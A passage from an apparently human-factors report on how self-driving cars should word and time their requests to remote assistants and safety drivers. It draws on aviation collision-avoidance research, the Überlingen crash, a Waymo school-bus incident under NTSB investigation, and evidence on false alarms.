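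Bands rule out some headings and leave the pilot to choose among the rest, which gives her a reason to keep looking at the traffic. This may protect her against a bad suggestion, but the experiment did not test that, because the researchers did not plan any wrong guidance.

Two incidental results hint at how pilots respond when the display is wrong. Half the pilots flew with noisy position data, which sometimes made a safely separated aircraft appear too close. The noise made little difference to how often pilots lost separation, but some manoeuvred to avoid aircraft that posed no threat. Twice, pilots using the single-colour bands turned back to their route too early. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the bands may have been calculated for an aircraft that turned differently from the simulated one. If so, the pilots lost separation on headings that the display showed as clear.

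Asking for permission also took time. Pilots responded in about 14 s to the most urgent alerts, for which they could act immediately, and in about 24 s to less urgent ones, for which they were supposed to consult air traffic control first. Shively and Fern attribute about 10 s to that conversation. A remote assistant who needs a supervisor's approval before letting a car cross a solid line would face a similar delay, and a better display would do little to shorten it.

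### What pilots prefer

Remote pilots seem to like specific suggestions. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026), nine professional remote pilots watched videos of encounters between two drones. The display showed bands of headings to avoid in some videos and one recommended route in others. Eight pilots preferred the route and one had no preference. The pilots also rated the route system as more competent and more trustworthy.

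The videos favoured the recommended route over the bands. For the videos with bands, the researchers simulated a pilot who always turned to the nearest permitted heading and then back towards the original course, which sent the drone back and forth. The route system used the intended paths of both aircraft and took the drone neatly behind the other one. The participants were therefore comparing two planning methods as well as two displays. Because the recommended route worked in both encounters, their preference for it is no evidence that they would have noticed a bad route.

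Performance data are less consistent. Results from NASA's second simulation somewhat favoured specific recommendations. But Shively and Fern mention a US Air Force study in which pilots responded faster with bands than with information or a specific recommendation, although the differences were not significant. NASA's team recommended suggestive guidance as the minimum for drones.

### Direct commands in the cockpit

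Airliners give pilots direct commands in the last seconds before a possible collision. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, uses radio signals from other aircraft's transponders to estimate their distance and altitude. If a collision looks possible, it first warns the pilot of the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command such as "Climb" or "Descend". When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate the commands so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

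The designers assumed that a pilot would begin to respond within 5 s of the first command, and within 2.5 s of any later command that strengthened or reversed it. That leaves no time to study the traffic and compare manoeuvres. But the response is simple, and pilots practise it in simulators. They change the aircraft's rate of climb or descent until it matches the rate shown on the display.

In a small NASA test with six drone pilots and four commercial pilots, the mean response time was 3.56 s for TCAS commands. For the alerts used in the drone studies, it was 7.36 s when immediate action was required and 9.35 s when it wasn't. The commands saved several seconds, at least for pilots who knew the experiment was about traffic alerts.

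Pilots on real flights do much worse. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski describe how EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, analysed radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of the commands, and in 58% of cases they failed to follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 s after the command, so slow responses were part of the problem, but pilots were still not following almost a third of the commands correctly.

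*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), reports that pilots did the opposite of what they were told for 34% of all commands. For "Climb" and "Descend" commands, FlightGlobal reports that opposite responses reached 22% and compliance never exceeded 30%, however long the command lasted. About half the pilots didn't climb or descend fast enough. If the two sources count opposite responses in the same way, these responses were more common with the other commands, such as those telling a climbing pilot to level off. Those commands may be harder to interpret because the right response depends on what the aircraft is already doing.

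Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed*, pilots reported not following 15% of commands and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. Some may have thought they had complied when radar would have shown that they changed their vertical speed too little. The most common reason for not following a command, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. These pilots trusted their own view of the situation more than the command.

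Disobeying a command isn't always a mistake. TCAS can't detect aircraft without transponders, so a command to avoid one aircraft could lead the pilot towards another that TCAS hasn't detected. Shively and Fern report that some pilots disobeyed commands in their test and cite this as a possible reason. A safety driver who hears "Steer left" could have an equally good reason to refuse if she sees a cyclist there that the car has missed.

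EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its study can't directly determine how much incorrect responses reduce safety. But the study still gives strong reason not to assume that a short, clear command will produce the right action, because these were professional pilots trained for this situation and using a system designed for it. The EUROCONTROL and IATA survey summary recommends regular simulator training with realistic scenarios that pilots don't know about in advance. Airbus has instead developed a function that helps the crew follow the command through the autopilot or guidance on the flight display. For a car, this supports the earlier point that if a system's assessment is certain enough to justify a "Brake" command, the system should usually brake by itself.

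### When two sources disagree

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, happened after an operator got opposite instructions from a person and a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 ft. The collision killed all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots on the Boeing, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

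The times below follow from the intervals that Learmount reports from the flight recorders and the air traffic control tapes.

| Seconds before collision | Instruction | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly | They began to descend within 7 s, without acknowledging the instruction |
| 36 | TCAS issued "Climb" in the Tupolev and "Descend" in the Boeing | The Tupolev crew continued down; the Boeing crew descended |
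| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction | The Tupolev crew acknowledged it and continued down |
| 8 | TCAS called for a faster climb in the Tupolev | The Tupolev crew continued down |
| 0 | | The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft |

By then the Boeing had lost about 1,100 ft. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed well below it, so following neither instruction would have been safer than following the controller's. That is because the commands are coordinated, and the safety of each assumes that the other crew doesn't do the opposite of its own command. The controller, who couldn't see the commands, told the Tupolev crew to do the opposite of theirs.

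The Tupolev crew noticed the conflict. One said that the TCAS command was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They had reason to believe the controller because his instruction came first, they were already following it, and he repeated it 7 s after the TCAS command, which may have seemed like confirmation. The word "Climb" gave them no reason to change their minds. A status message that the other aircraft was descending might have, although they would have had only seconds to absorb it.

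According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, German investigators found that the international rules on responding to TCAS commands were ambiguous, so regulators and manufacturers interpreted the rules differently. The rules now give a TCAS command priority over a controller's instruction.

EUROCONTROL (2002) describes another such conflict. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 737 to descend when the aircraft was less than 5 nautical miles from an ATR 72 at the same level. A few seconds later, TCAS issued coordinated commands that directed the ATR 72, rather than the 737, to descend.

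Road operators can face similar conflicts. A car might propose to move forward while a firefighter waves it back, or a safety driver might hear the car's takeover request while a remote monitor tells her over the intercom to leave the controls alone. The company has to decide in advance which source takes priority and make sure everyone involved knows. In both examples, priority should probably go to the person who can see the road directly, since neither the car nor the remote monitor has a better view. TCAS takes priority over the controller because it has newer and more precise information about the two aircraft and has coordinated their movements.

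### How well the aircraft results apply to cars

Training is better in aviation than in much of road transport. Airline pilots practise responding to TCAS in simulators, and the icing experiment used commercial pilots. Waymo certifies its remote assistants for particular types of request, but an ordinary driver in a Level 3 car may never have practised a takeover. Such a driver would probably follow direct commands less reliably than a pilot.

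A pilot may go years without a TCAS command, whereas a remote assistant can review dozens of suggestions in a shift, which complicates the comparison between them. The assistant gets far more practice, but also more chances to fall into the habit of approving suggestions at a glance. Studies of rare emergencies can't show how strong that habit becomes.

Reliability is probably the weakest part of the analogy. TCAS solves a narrow problem using measured distances and altitudes. A road vehicle usually makes suggestions when its software is already having difficulty, so they may be much less reliable than its driving overall. A car could handle 9,999 out of 10,000 junctions correctly and still make a bad suggestion in a fifth of the cases where it asks for help. That 80% accuracy would fall short of both thresholds calculated above. The company therefore has to measure how reliable suggestions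 are in those cases before it can tell whether they help.

Traffic density also makes commands riskier on the road. TCAS can usually direct a pilot up or down into empty air. A car that swerves to avoid a pedestrian may enter the path of a bus, and a parked van or a kerb may leave it nowhere else to go. The car also can't coordinate with the pedestrian, who may step the same way. The more things a manoeuvre could hit, the more an operator needs to see before she agrees to it, so the results from encounters between two aircraft probably overstate how well short instructions would work in a city.

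Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop while its operator thinks. If a status display leaves a pilot with an iced wing thinking for 20 s, she may run out of altitude. The operator of a car waiting behind a van can usually take those 20 s without much harm. Sarter and Schroeder's preference for status displays therefore applies more strongly to a stopped car than to the aircraft they studied. It applies less well to a moving car with a safety driver, whose situation is closer to a pilot's.

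The ROADS and Coventry experiments don't measure over-reliance on wrong advice, because participants in both could do well by simply trusting the machine. Until a study measures it with remote assistants and realistic road scenes, the 89% figure is better read as a sign of how badly things can go than as a forecast for a remote centre.

### When to use which display

The table extrapolates these results from aircraft to road vehicles, and the road examples have not been tested in this form. It assumes that the car brakes or stops by itself if the operator does nothing.

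| Display | Use it when | Avoid it when | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status only | The operator can judge something the car can't, has time to do so, and could cause serious harm by agreeing to a bad plan | She has only a few seconds, or has to calculate distances and speeds that the car can measure better | "Officer in the road, can't read hand signals" |
| Options ruled out | The car is good at detecting conflicts, and several acceptable choices remain | The car may have missed an object that would close one of the remaining options | Shading over each lane that the car can't enter safely |
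| One suggested plan | Measured reliability on similar requests is well above the threshold, and the operator can check the doubtful part on her screen | The car is unsure what the scene is, or the operator has no independent evidence | "Van looks parked. Cross the solid line to pass when clear?" |
| Direct command | A trained person has seconds to respond, the action is simple and rehearsed, and the car can't carry it out | The car can act by itself, or another person may give a conflicting instruction | "Steer left", after the automatic steering has failed |

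An interface can combine these displays. In NASA's second simulation, pilots did best with both a recommended manoeuvre and a tool for testing alternatives, although the evidence is weak. In the van example, the car could draw its suggested path and shade the areas it has classified as closed. If the shading covers an empty lane, or leaves out the space beside an opening van door, the operator can see that the car's assessment is wrong. She could not see this from the suggestion "Pass on the left" alone.

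## How to word the message

Companies seldom publish the exact words their vehicles send to operators. One request from a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, is public because the NTSB is investigating what the car did next. The request is a short question, and most people would notice nothing wrong with it.

### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers approaching a stopped bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped.

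An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed the bus, the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

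Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars had prompted the question. The NTSB's page gives the order of events but no reason for the question.

These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It opened the investigation in January 2026, after earlier incidents in Austin. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave a duration of 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24. The NTSB doesn't appear to have published anything on the January incident since its 3 March account.

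Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a bus set off too early because the software had concluded that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for a bus with red lights or a stop arm over getting out of the way. But this rule works only if the software has determined that the signals are on, and the question suggests that in January it hadn't. An operator who wrongly answers "No" can therefore keep the car from applying the rule.

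Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, was examining whether the recall update was adequate, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Koopman warns against guessing the cause before the NTSB has finished. Nobody has published why the assistant answered "No", and the wording may not have affected the answer. A designer can still find weaknesses in the question just by reading it.

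### Weaknesses of the question

The first weakness is that the message combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. Although "Yes" confirms both, "No" could mean that either is wrong. An assistant who mistakes the bus for an ordinary coach gives the same answer as one who recognises a school bus but misses its lights. Neither the car nor anyone who reads the log afterwards can determine from that answer which assumption to correct.

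Combining the two questions also makes a wrong "No" more likely. Suppose an assistant misjudges each point 3% of the time, and the two mistakes are independent. When a school bus has its signals on, she will wrongly answer "No" in about 6% of cases, because either mistake leads to that answer.

"Active signals" is vague as well. An American school bus typically has amber lights for approaching a stop and red lights for the stop itself, along with indicators, hazard lights and stop arms. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, reported that Waymo had met the school district in December to review data on various light patterns, so the lights evidently vary enough to need studying. The person writing the question could specify which lights count, so that the assistant doesn't have to work it out.

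The assistant can't tell from the question what her reply will do. Her answer may release the car to drive past children, though she seems only to be describing a picture. The reply that releases the car is "No", which people normally use to refuse permission. An assistant who glances at a stopped car and a school bus may think she is being asked whether the car can go, and answer "No" to hold it back, which would send it forward.

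The signals can change within seconds, but the question doesn't give the time of the image it refers to. A strobing light is dark for part of every cycle, so even a recent still image can show it as off. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live feeds from the exterior cameras, a 3D view of what the car perceives and a way to rewind the video, all of which would help. The NTSB has not published what the assistant in Novi looked at, or for how long.

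The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo (2026) reports a typical delay of 150 ms for its American centres. Even over a perfect connection, an image the car captured before the signals came on could have misled the assistant.

The question also gives equal weight to its two possible errors. A wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting until the bus leaves or someone corrects the mistake, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. If passing wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should pass only when the probability that the signals are on is below about 0.1%.

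An operator's answer can't easily provide that much certainty. In the earlier van example, the software's estimate was 90% and assistants were right 95% of the time. With those figures, the probability that the signals are on is still 32% after one "No". A second assistant's "No" would reduce it to 2.4% and a third's to 0.13%, which is still slightly too high. These figures also assume that the assistants make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if they are all looking at the same poor image.

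The car can get much better evidence by waiting for the arms to fold in or the bus to drive off. A question is useful mainly when neither happens, for instance because the bus is parked for the day.

### Three ways to rewrite it

The table shows how long each question and its reply buttons take to read at the assumed four words a second. The NTSB doesn't describe the buttons, so the "Yes" and "No" in the first row are assumed.

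| Version | Question | Reply buttons | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "is this a school bus with active signals?" | Yes / No | 10 | 2.5 s |
| Stop arm only | "Is the bus's stop arm out?" | Yes / No / Can't tell | 10 | 2.5 s |
| Choice of signals | "School bus ahead, left. What is it showing?" | Red lights or stop arm / Neither / Can't tell | 16 | 4 s |
| Action on the buttons | "Possible school bus ahead, left. Car is waiting." | Keep waiting: red lights or stop arm / Pass bus: lights off, arm in / Can't tell: keep waiting | 25 | 6.25 s |

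The stop-arm question takes no longer to read than the original and directs the assistant to one solid object that doesn't flash. But if the red lights are on and the arm has jammed, the correct answer, "No", gives the car incorrect information about what it may do. "No" also still releases the car.

With the choice of signals, the assistant reports what she sees instead of agreeing or disagreeing. Waymo already uses questions like this. Its 2024 description gives the example of a car asking which lane a set of traffic cones is meant to close, and The Autopian quotes the company as stating that the requests are often multiple-choice. An answer like "left lane" can't be mistaken for a refusal. For the bus, this version takes 1.5 s longer than the original, and the assistant still has to guess what the car will do after "Neither".

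The last version is the best of the three for a stopped car. To send the car past the bus, the assistant has to press a button labelled "Pass", beside the two conditions that make passing lawful. If she is unsure, the car waits. This version takes 3.75 s longer to read than the original, but when the signals are on, the car has to wait anyway, so the extra time causes no delay. The extra time also shrinks with practice, since an assistant who has seen the same three buttons many times will recognise them without reading every word.

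If it is also uncertain whether the vehicle is a school bus, the car should send that question separately and treat the vehicle as a school bus until the operator answers. "Is this a school bus?" and three short replies take about 2.25 s to read. Including the average response time from the takeover studies and Waymo's latency in both directions, the second exchange adds about 5 s. This delay is acceptable because the operator's answer then has only one meaning.

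None of these wordings solves the timing problem by itself. As with any request, the image has to be live, and the car has to withdraw the question if the scene changes. The car shouldn't proceed on a "Pass" that arrives after the image has frozen.

### What cockpit alerts can teach

Aircraft designers have long had to describe problems in a few words. The main American guidance on alerts for airliner crews is FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), which FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) lists as still active. As summarised in U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), it recommends that text alerts use three elements in a consistent format: a general heading, the specific part or location, and the nature of the condition. For example, "FUEL", "L" and "LOW" would mean that the left tank is running out.

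For a car, the same order gives "School bus, ahead left, signals unclear". The assistant learns first what kind of problem it is, then where to look, and then what to look for. If every message follows this order, she can find the location without reading the rest. Under the American military standard *MIL-STD-411F*, a standard order is desirable, but a clear statement of the problem matters more. If a fallen tree has a power line tangled in it, the message should say so in a plain sentence, even if that breaks the order.

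Cockpit messages can be so short partly because they direct the crew to the correct checklist for the rest of the instructions. A remote assistant who has only the message needs it to include the decision and its consequence. A company that wrote a procedure for each common type of request could send shorter messages, but only to assistants who know the procedures well. For a school bus, the procedure might be to check the arm, watch the red lights for two seconds, and look for children on both sides of the road.

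The time budget sets the message's maximum length. An operator who reads four words a second can read 4 × (*T* − *L* − *R*) words, where *T* is the time budget, *L* is the latency in both directions, and *R* is the time she needs for everything except reading. Designers should use a slow operator's *R*, such as the 7.8 s from the earlier worked example. With Motional's latencies, a 15-second budget leaves time for 27 words and a 10-second budget for seven. The 25-word version of the bus question would just fit into 15 seconds.

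A safety driver with 8 s loses no time to latency, but a slow driver would still have only 0.2 s left to read. The message for safety drivers should therefore be a sound or symbol that works without text. The limits for remote assistants are probably too generous, because participants took much longer in the German remote workplace.

Each message should ask for one decision, though it can mention more than one fact. "Red lights or stop arm" names two signals, but either one has the same consequence, so the assistant can answer as soon as she sees one. A question shouldn't combine facts that would lead to different actions. "Is the lane closed and the shoulder clear?" is a bad question because "no" could mean that the lane is open or that it is closed and the shoulder is blocked, and the car should respond differently in each case.

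Negative questions also need care because their answers can be ambiguous. Asked "Is the road not blocked?", some operators will answer "Yes" to mean that it is clear, and others will answer "No" to mean that it isn't blocked. "Is the road clear?" is shorter and has only one reading. Buttons labelled with actions, such as "Wait" and "Pass", are safer still because their meaning stays the same even if the operator misreads the question.

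### When to add sound

FAA (2022) sorts cockpit alerts by how quickly the crew has to notice and respond. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The road examples in the last two columns are a judgement about how the same classes would apply to vehicles.

| Class | What the crew has to do | Road example | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and respond at once | A safety driver has to steer or brake | Loud sound or vibration, with a symbol |
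| Caution | Notice at once and respond afterwards | A car has stopped in a live lane and needs advice | One chime, with the message on screen |
| Advisory | Be aware, and perhaps respond later | A car is waiting in a parking bay | Message on screen only |

The classes depend on urgency, not on how bad a mistake would be. The Austin request was a caution at most. The car was standing in a traffic lane, so the assistant needed to notice the request promptly, but then she needed time to look. An insistent alarm would have been wrong because it could have rushed her, and a hasty answer could do a lot of harm.

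According to guidance that the U.S. Department of Transportation compiled, the tone for a time-critical warning should repeat until the danger is over, unless it interferes with the crew's response. Repetition suits a safety driver who hasn't yet taken the wheel, but it would distract a remote assistant studying a school bus. The assistant should be able to silence the tone by opening the request, much as the FAA requires that pilots be able to acknowledge and suppress most attention-getting signals.

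The guidance also recommends that the visual and audio parts of a time-critical warning agree. If a safety driver hears "Brake" while the screen shows an arrow to the left, she has to choose between them when she has little time to react.

The way an employer evaluates assistants can pressure them to rush, even if the message makes no sound. Replies published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey show that Motional evaluates its assistants partly on how long they take to connect to and resolve a request. Speed is a natural thing to measure, but if it counts for too much, assistants will skim even a well-worded message.

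### When to mark the image

A message that refers to an object should usually mark it on the video. If three vans are in view, an outline around one identifies it without the operator having to read "the white van behind the blue car". For the school bus, the most useful mark would enclose the driver's side, where the stop arms are, with an enlarged live view of that area beside it.

The mark should show where to look without answering the question. A box labelled "School bus: signals off" would invite the assistant to agree with the software on the point the software was unsure about. If marks come only from the software's detections, a stop arm it missed will go unmarked, and an assistant who is used to seeing marks may assume the unmarked area is empty. Marking the whole side of the bus avoids this.

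Colour alone isn't a reliable mark. According to Waymo's 2026 post, the company tests its remote assistants for colour blindness, but safety drivers or other companies' staff may not have been tested. It helps everyone if the mark changes shape as well as colour, as the nozzle indicator did in the farm-sprayer study.

A request about the whole scene, such as whether a street is flooded, needs no mark, because a box around one puddle could narrow the assistant's attention too much.

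### Messages written by a language model

Fixed templates work only for situations someone has foreseen. A company can prepare messages for school buses, vans and closed lanes, but it probably won't have one for a wedding party taking photographs in the road. A language model, which is software trained to produce text, could write a new message for that scene. A vision-language model, which also takes images as input, could write it directly from the camera picture.

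Wong has published what appear to be the instructions, more than 1,200 lines long, for an unreleased assistant in Waymo's cars that uses Google's Gemini model. It would answer riders' questions, control functions such as the climate settings, and reassure riders. Operators need almost the opposite kind of message, because a friendly, reassuring sentence gives them a reason not to check the car's assessment.

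Waymo's 2024 description of its requests to remote staff doesn't mention a language model. The Coventry experiment and the simulator study of "how" and "why" messages both used wording fixed in advance, so neither shows whether operators cope well with generated text. Arguments about generated text therefore rest mostly on how the software works.

Driving software usually stops because of a calculation, which it doesn't put into words. For example, it may have calculated a 50% probability that a delivery van is about to pull out, when it is allowed to pass only if the probability is below 10%. A vision-language model that receives only the camera image doesn't have that calculation, so it writes a likely reason for a car to stop in such a scene. In most scenes, that is also the actual reason. But vehicles send requests from scenes that their software found difficult, where the two reasons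 are most likely to differ.

Suppose the model detects a man carrying parcels beside the van and writes "Stopped for a pedestrian unloading. Pass when he is clear?" The assistant watches him step onto the pavement and approves. She hasn't judged whether the van is about to move, because the message didn't mention it. If the system treats her approval as confirmation that the van will stay put, the car may pull out just as the van does.

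This fault is hard for the operator to catch because the message matches the video, which really does show a man with parcels. The video doesn't show the software's calculations, so a message can describe the street accurately and still be wrong about the car. An invented object, such as a cyclist who isn't there, is easier to notice.

Asking the model to explain further doesn't solve the problem, because the model can write another plausible paragraph from the same image. Even when one model both plans the path and writes the explanation, they are separate outputs, and good grammar in the explanation is no evidence that it describes the path. Words such as "probably" are particularly risky because a model can write them without calculating a probability.

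A safer design gives the language model the driving software's record of the problem and asks it only to rephrase that. The record for the van might list the object, its position, the doubtful prediction and the manoeuvre that depends on it. A simple program can then check that the sentence mentions the same object and the same doubt, and send a fixed template instead if either is missing. The check will miss subtler changes, such as rewording "the van may move" as "the van may be moving", which describes a different danger.

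Engineers can test whether the message depends on the record by keeping the image the same and changing the recorded cause from the van to a cyclist behind it. If the message still describes the van, the model is generating it from the image.

### Templates or generated text

| | Fixed template | Generated from the software's record | Generated from the camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes it can describe | Those that someone foresaw | Those that the record can represent | Almost any visible scene |
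| Match with the driving software | Exact, if the software fills it in correctly | Usually good, but rephrasing can change the meaning | Uncertain, especially in unusual scenes |
| Typical failure | Too general, such as "Stopped, cause unknown" | A detail missing or altered | A convincing but wrong reason |
| Can the operator notice the failure? | Usually | Sometimes | Seldom, if the sentence fits the video |
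| Reading | Fast after practice | Slower if the wording varies | Slower if the wording varies |

How a method fails matters more than how often it fails. Suppose a fleet sends 10,000 requests a day. If templates cover 95% of them, 500 requests will arrive with "Stopped, cause unknown", and the assistants will know they have to work out the problem themselves. If generated text gives the right reason 99% of the time, only 100 messages will be wrong, but they will look like the rest, and an assistant who has read 99 good explanations will probably believe the next one.

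For now, the question and the reply buttons should come from templates, because they determine what the car does next. People have to read and approve each template before it is used, which is practical for a few hundred messages but impossible for sentences a model writes on the spot. A language model could still help by drafting templates for that review, or by suggesting new ones for scenes that are often labeled "cause unknown".

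Generated text can also be useful as an optional description. If the template reads "Stopped, cause unknown", adding a line such as "Camera description: people posing for photographs in the road" could save the assistant several seconds. The label makes clear that the line describes the picture, not the reason the car stopped.

A vision-language model might be more useful for checking the assistant's answer than for writing the message. In a case like the one in Austin, it could check the live video for a stop arm after the assistant has answered. If she chose "Pass" and the model detected an arm, the car would stay put and send the question to someone else. The model's mistakes would mostly cause delays, as long as the car never treated the model's failure to detect an arm as permission to go.

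## When to send a message and how many vehicles one operator can cover

Every message takes an operator's time, even if the vehicle would have solved the problem by itself. The company therefore has to decide how strong the signs of trouble must be before the vehicle sends a message. This choice affects how carefully operators read messages and how many vehicles each operator can cover.

### Missed cases and false alarms

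Suppose a fleet's vehicles stop 10,000 times and need help at 100 of those stops. At the other 9,900, they are waiting for a light, a passenger or a gap in traffic and will soon move off. At each stop, a detector in the software determines whether to send a message. It sends one at 95% of the stops where a vehicle needs help (its sensitivity) and sends nothing at 95% of the others (its specificity).

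The detector reports 95 of the stuck vehicles and misses five. It also sends 495 needless messages, from 5% of the 9,900 ordinary stops. Only 95 of the 590 messages, or 16%, come from a vehicle that needs help, so an operator who opens one will usually find nothing to do. This happens even though the detector is right 95% of the time, because ordinary stops are 99 times as common as stops that need help.

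The company can trade one error for the other by moving the sending threshold. The table shows the same detector at five thresholds, assuming that the detector gives each stop a score and that the scores for the two groups of stops follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Stuck vehicles reported | Stuck vehicles missed | Needless messages | Share of messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
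| Very low | 99 | 1 | 1,660 | 6% |
| Low (the example above) | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 221 | 29% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 71 | 53% |
| Very high | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from the second row to the first finds four more stuck vehicles but adds 1,165 needless messages, or about 290 for each additional vehicle. If each message takes an operator a minute, that is nearly five hours of work for each additional vehicle found.

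If missing a stuck vehicle is *m* times as bad as sending a needless message, the vehicle should send a message whenever the probability that it needs help is above 1/(1 + *m*). For *m* = 20, that threshold is about 5%. The threshold should be lower for a car in a live lane than for one in a parking bay, because missing the car in the live lane could do more harm.

Designers of safety systems tend to set alarm thresholds very low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and says it causes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces.

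A better detector reduces false alarms without missing more vehicles. If the specificity in the example rose to 99%, there would be 99 needless messages instead of 495, and about half of all messages would be needed.

Waiting before sending a message also helps, because many stops end by themselves. In the Coventry experiment on remote monitoring, Bogg and Birrell designed about 68% of stops to last long enough to trigger the amber border, so a 10-second wait would have filtered out about a third of them. A car in a live lane can less easily wait that long, so it could queue its request at once and withdraw it if the way clears.

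### How false alarms change what operators do

An operator can depend on an alert system in two ways. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, define compliance as acting when there is an alert, and reliance as taking no precautions when there is none. A remote monitor complies when she looks at a vehicle that has sent a message, and relies on the system when she leaves the others alone.

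Several experiments suggest that people don't respond to false alarms and misses as theory predicts. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If people did behave this way, a company whose detector never missed a stuck vehicle could send many needless messages without making its operators worry about the vehicles that hadn't sent one.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while checking whether a hard-to-read gauge had left its safe range. The two tasks had equal priority, and the gauge failed in half of the trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these two aids erred only with false alarms and the other only with misses, and the researchers told participants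 which error to expect.

| | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures reported after an alarm | 93% | 100% |
| Failures reported when the aid was wrong | 35% of false alarms | 95% of missed failures |
| Failures reported when the aid was correctly silent | 8% | 18% |
| Accuracy at detecting failures (*d′*, higher is better) | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Joystick error (lower is better) | 243 | 182 |

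Participants with no aid had an accuracy of 3.03, so both imperfect aids seem to have made detection worse, although the difference was statistically significant only for the aid with false alarms. That aid also led to significantly lower accuracy than the one with misses. The two aids did not differ significantly in joystick error.

Participants whose aid gave false alarms still confirmed 93% of the real alarms, but they also accepted a third of the false ones. Even when there was no alarm, they controlled the joystick worse than people with a perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the false alarms had also reduced these participants' reliance on the aid, so they kept checking the gauge themselves even though the aid never missed a failure.

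An eye-tracking experiment supports this explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had pilots fly a simulated drone while an aid monitored its systems. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, according to Dixon and colleagues.

Wiczorek and colleagues had sixty students look for the digit 3 in blurred images after a red or green cue indicated whether it was there. Cues of either color could be wrong. Participants relied on both colors when 95% of the red cues were right, but they didn't rely on the green cues at all when only 75% of the red ones were right, even though 90% of the green cues were right in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how participants responded to the red ones.

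If remote monitors respond in the same way, needless messages will make them check the silent vehicles more often. This could help if the detector misses many stuck vehicles, but each monitor can then cover fewer vehicles. Remote assistants see only the vehicles that send requests, so their main risk is that after finding nothing wrong in five messages, they may dismiss the sixth too quickly.

Results from driving studies are less consistent. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether the system was highly reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In another simulator study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

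The laboratory results probably understate how many false alarms a fleet would produce. Signals or failures occurred in half of the trials in both student experiments, and 56% of the alarms from the aid that gave false alarms were real, whereas only 16% of the messages in the fleet example are needed. However, an operator can often recognise a needless message from the video in a few seconds, which was harder to do with the gauge the students used.

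### Messages with more than one grade

A vehicle can use two thresholds instead of one. In the fleet example, it could send "Assistance needed" above the high threshold and "Possible assistance needed" between the two. Of the 151 messages in the first grade, 53% would be needed, compared with 15 of the 439 in the second, or about 3%.

Operators would then have good reason to respond quickly to high-grade messages, but they might learn to ignore the low grade, which contains 15 stuck vehicles. Low-grade messages should therefore appear without a sound, and if a vehicle still hasn't moved after a set time, it should raise its message to the high grade.

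There is little direct evidence on how well grading works for remote operators. The Coventry vehicles used similar wording but sent no false requests, so the experiment couldn't show whether people learn to neglect the lower grade. The graded bands in NASA's drone simulation showed how serious a conflict was, not how likely the system was to be right.

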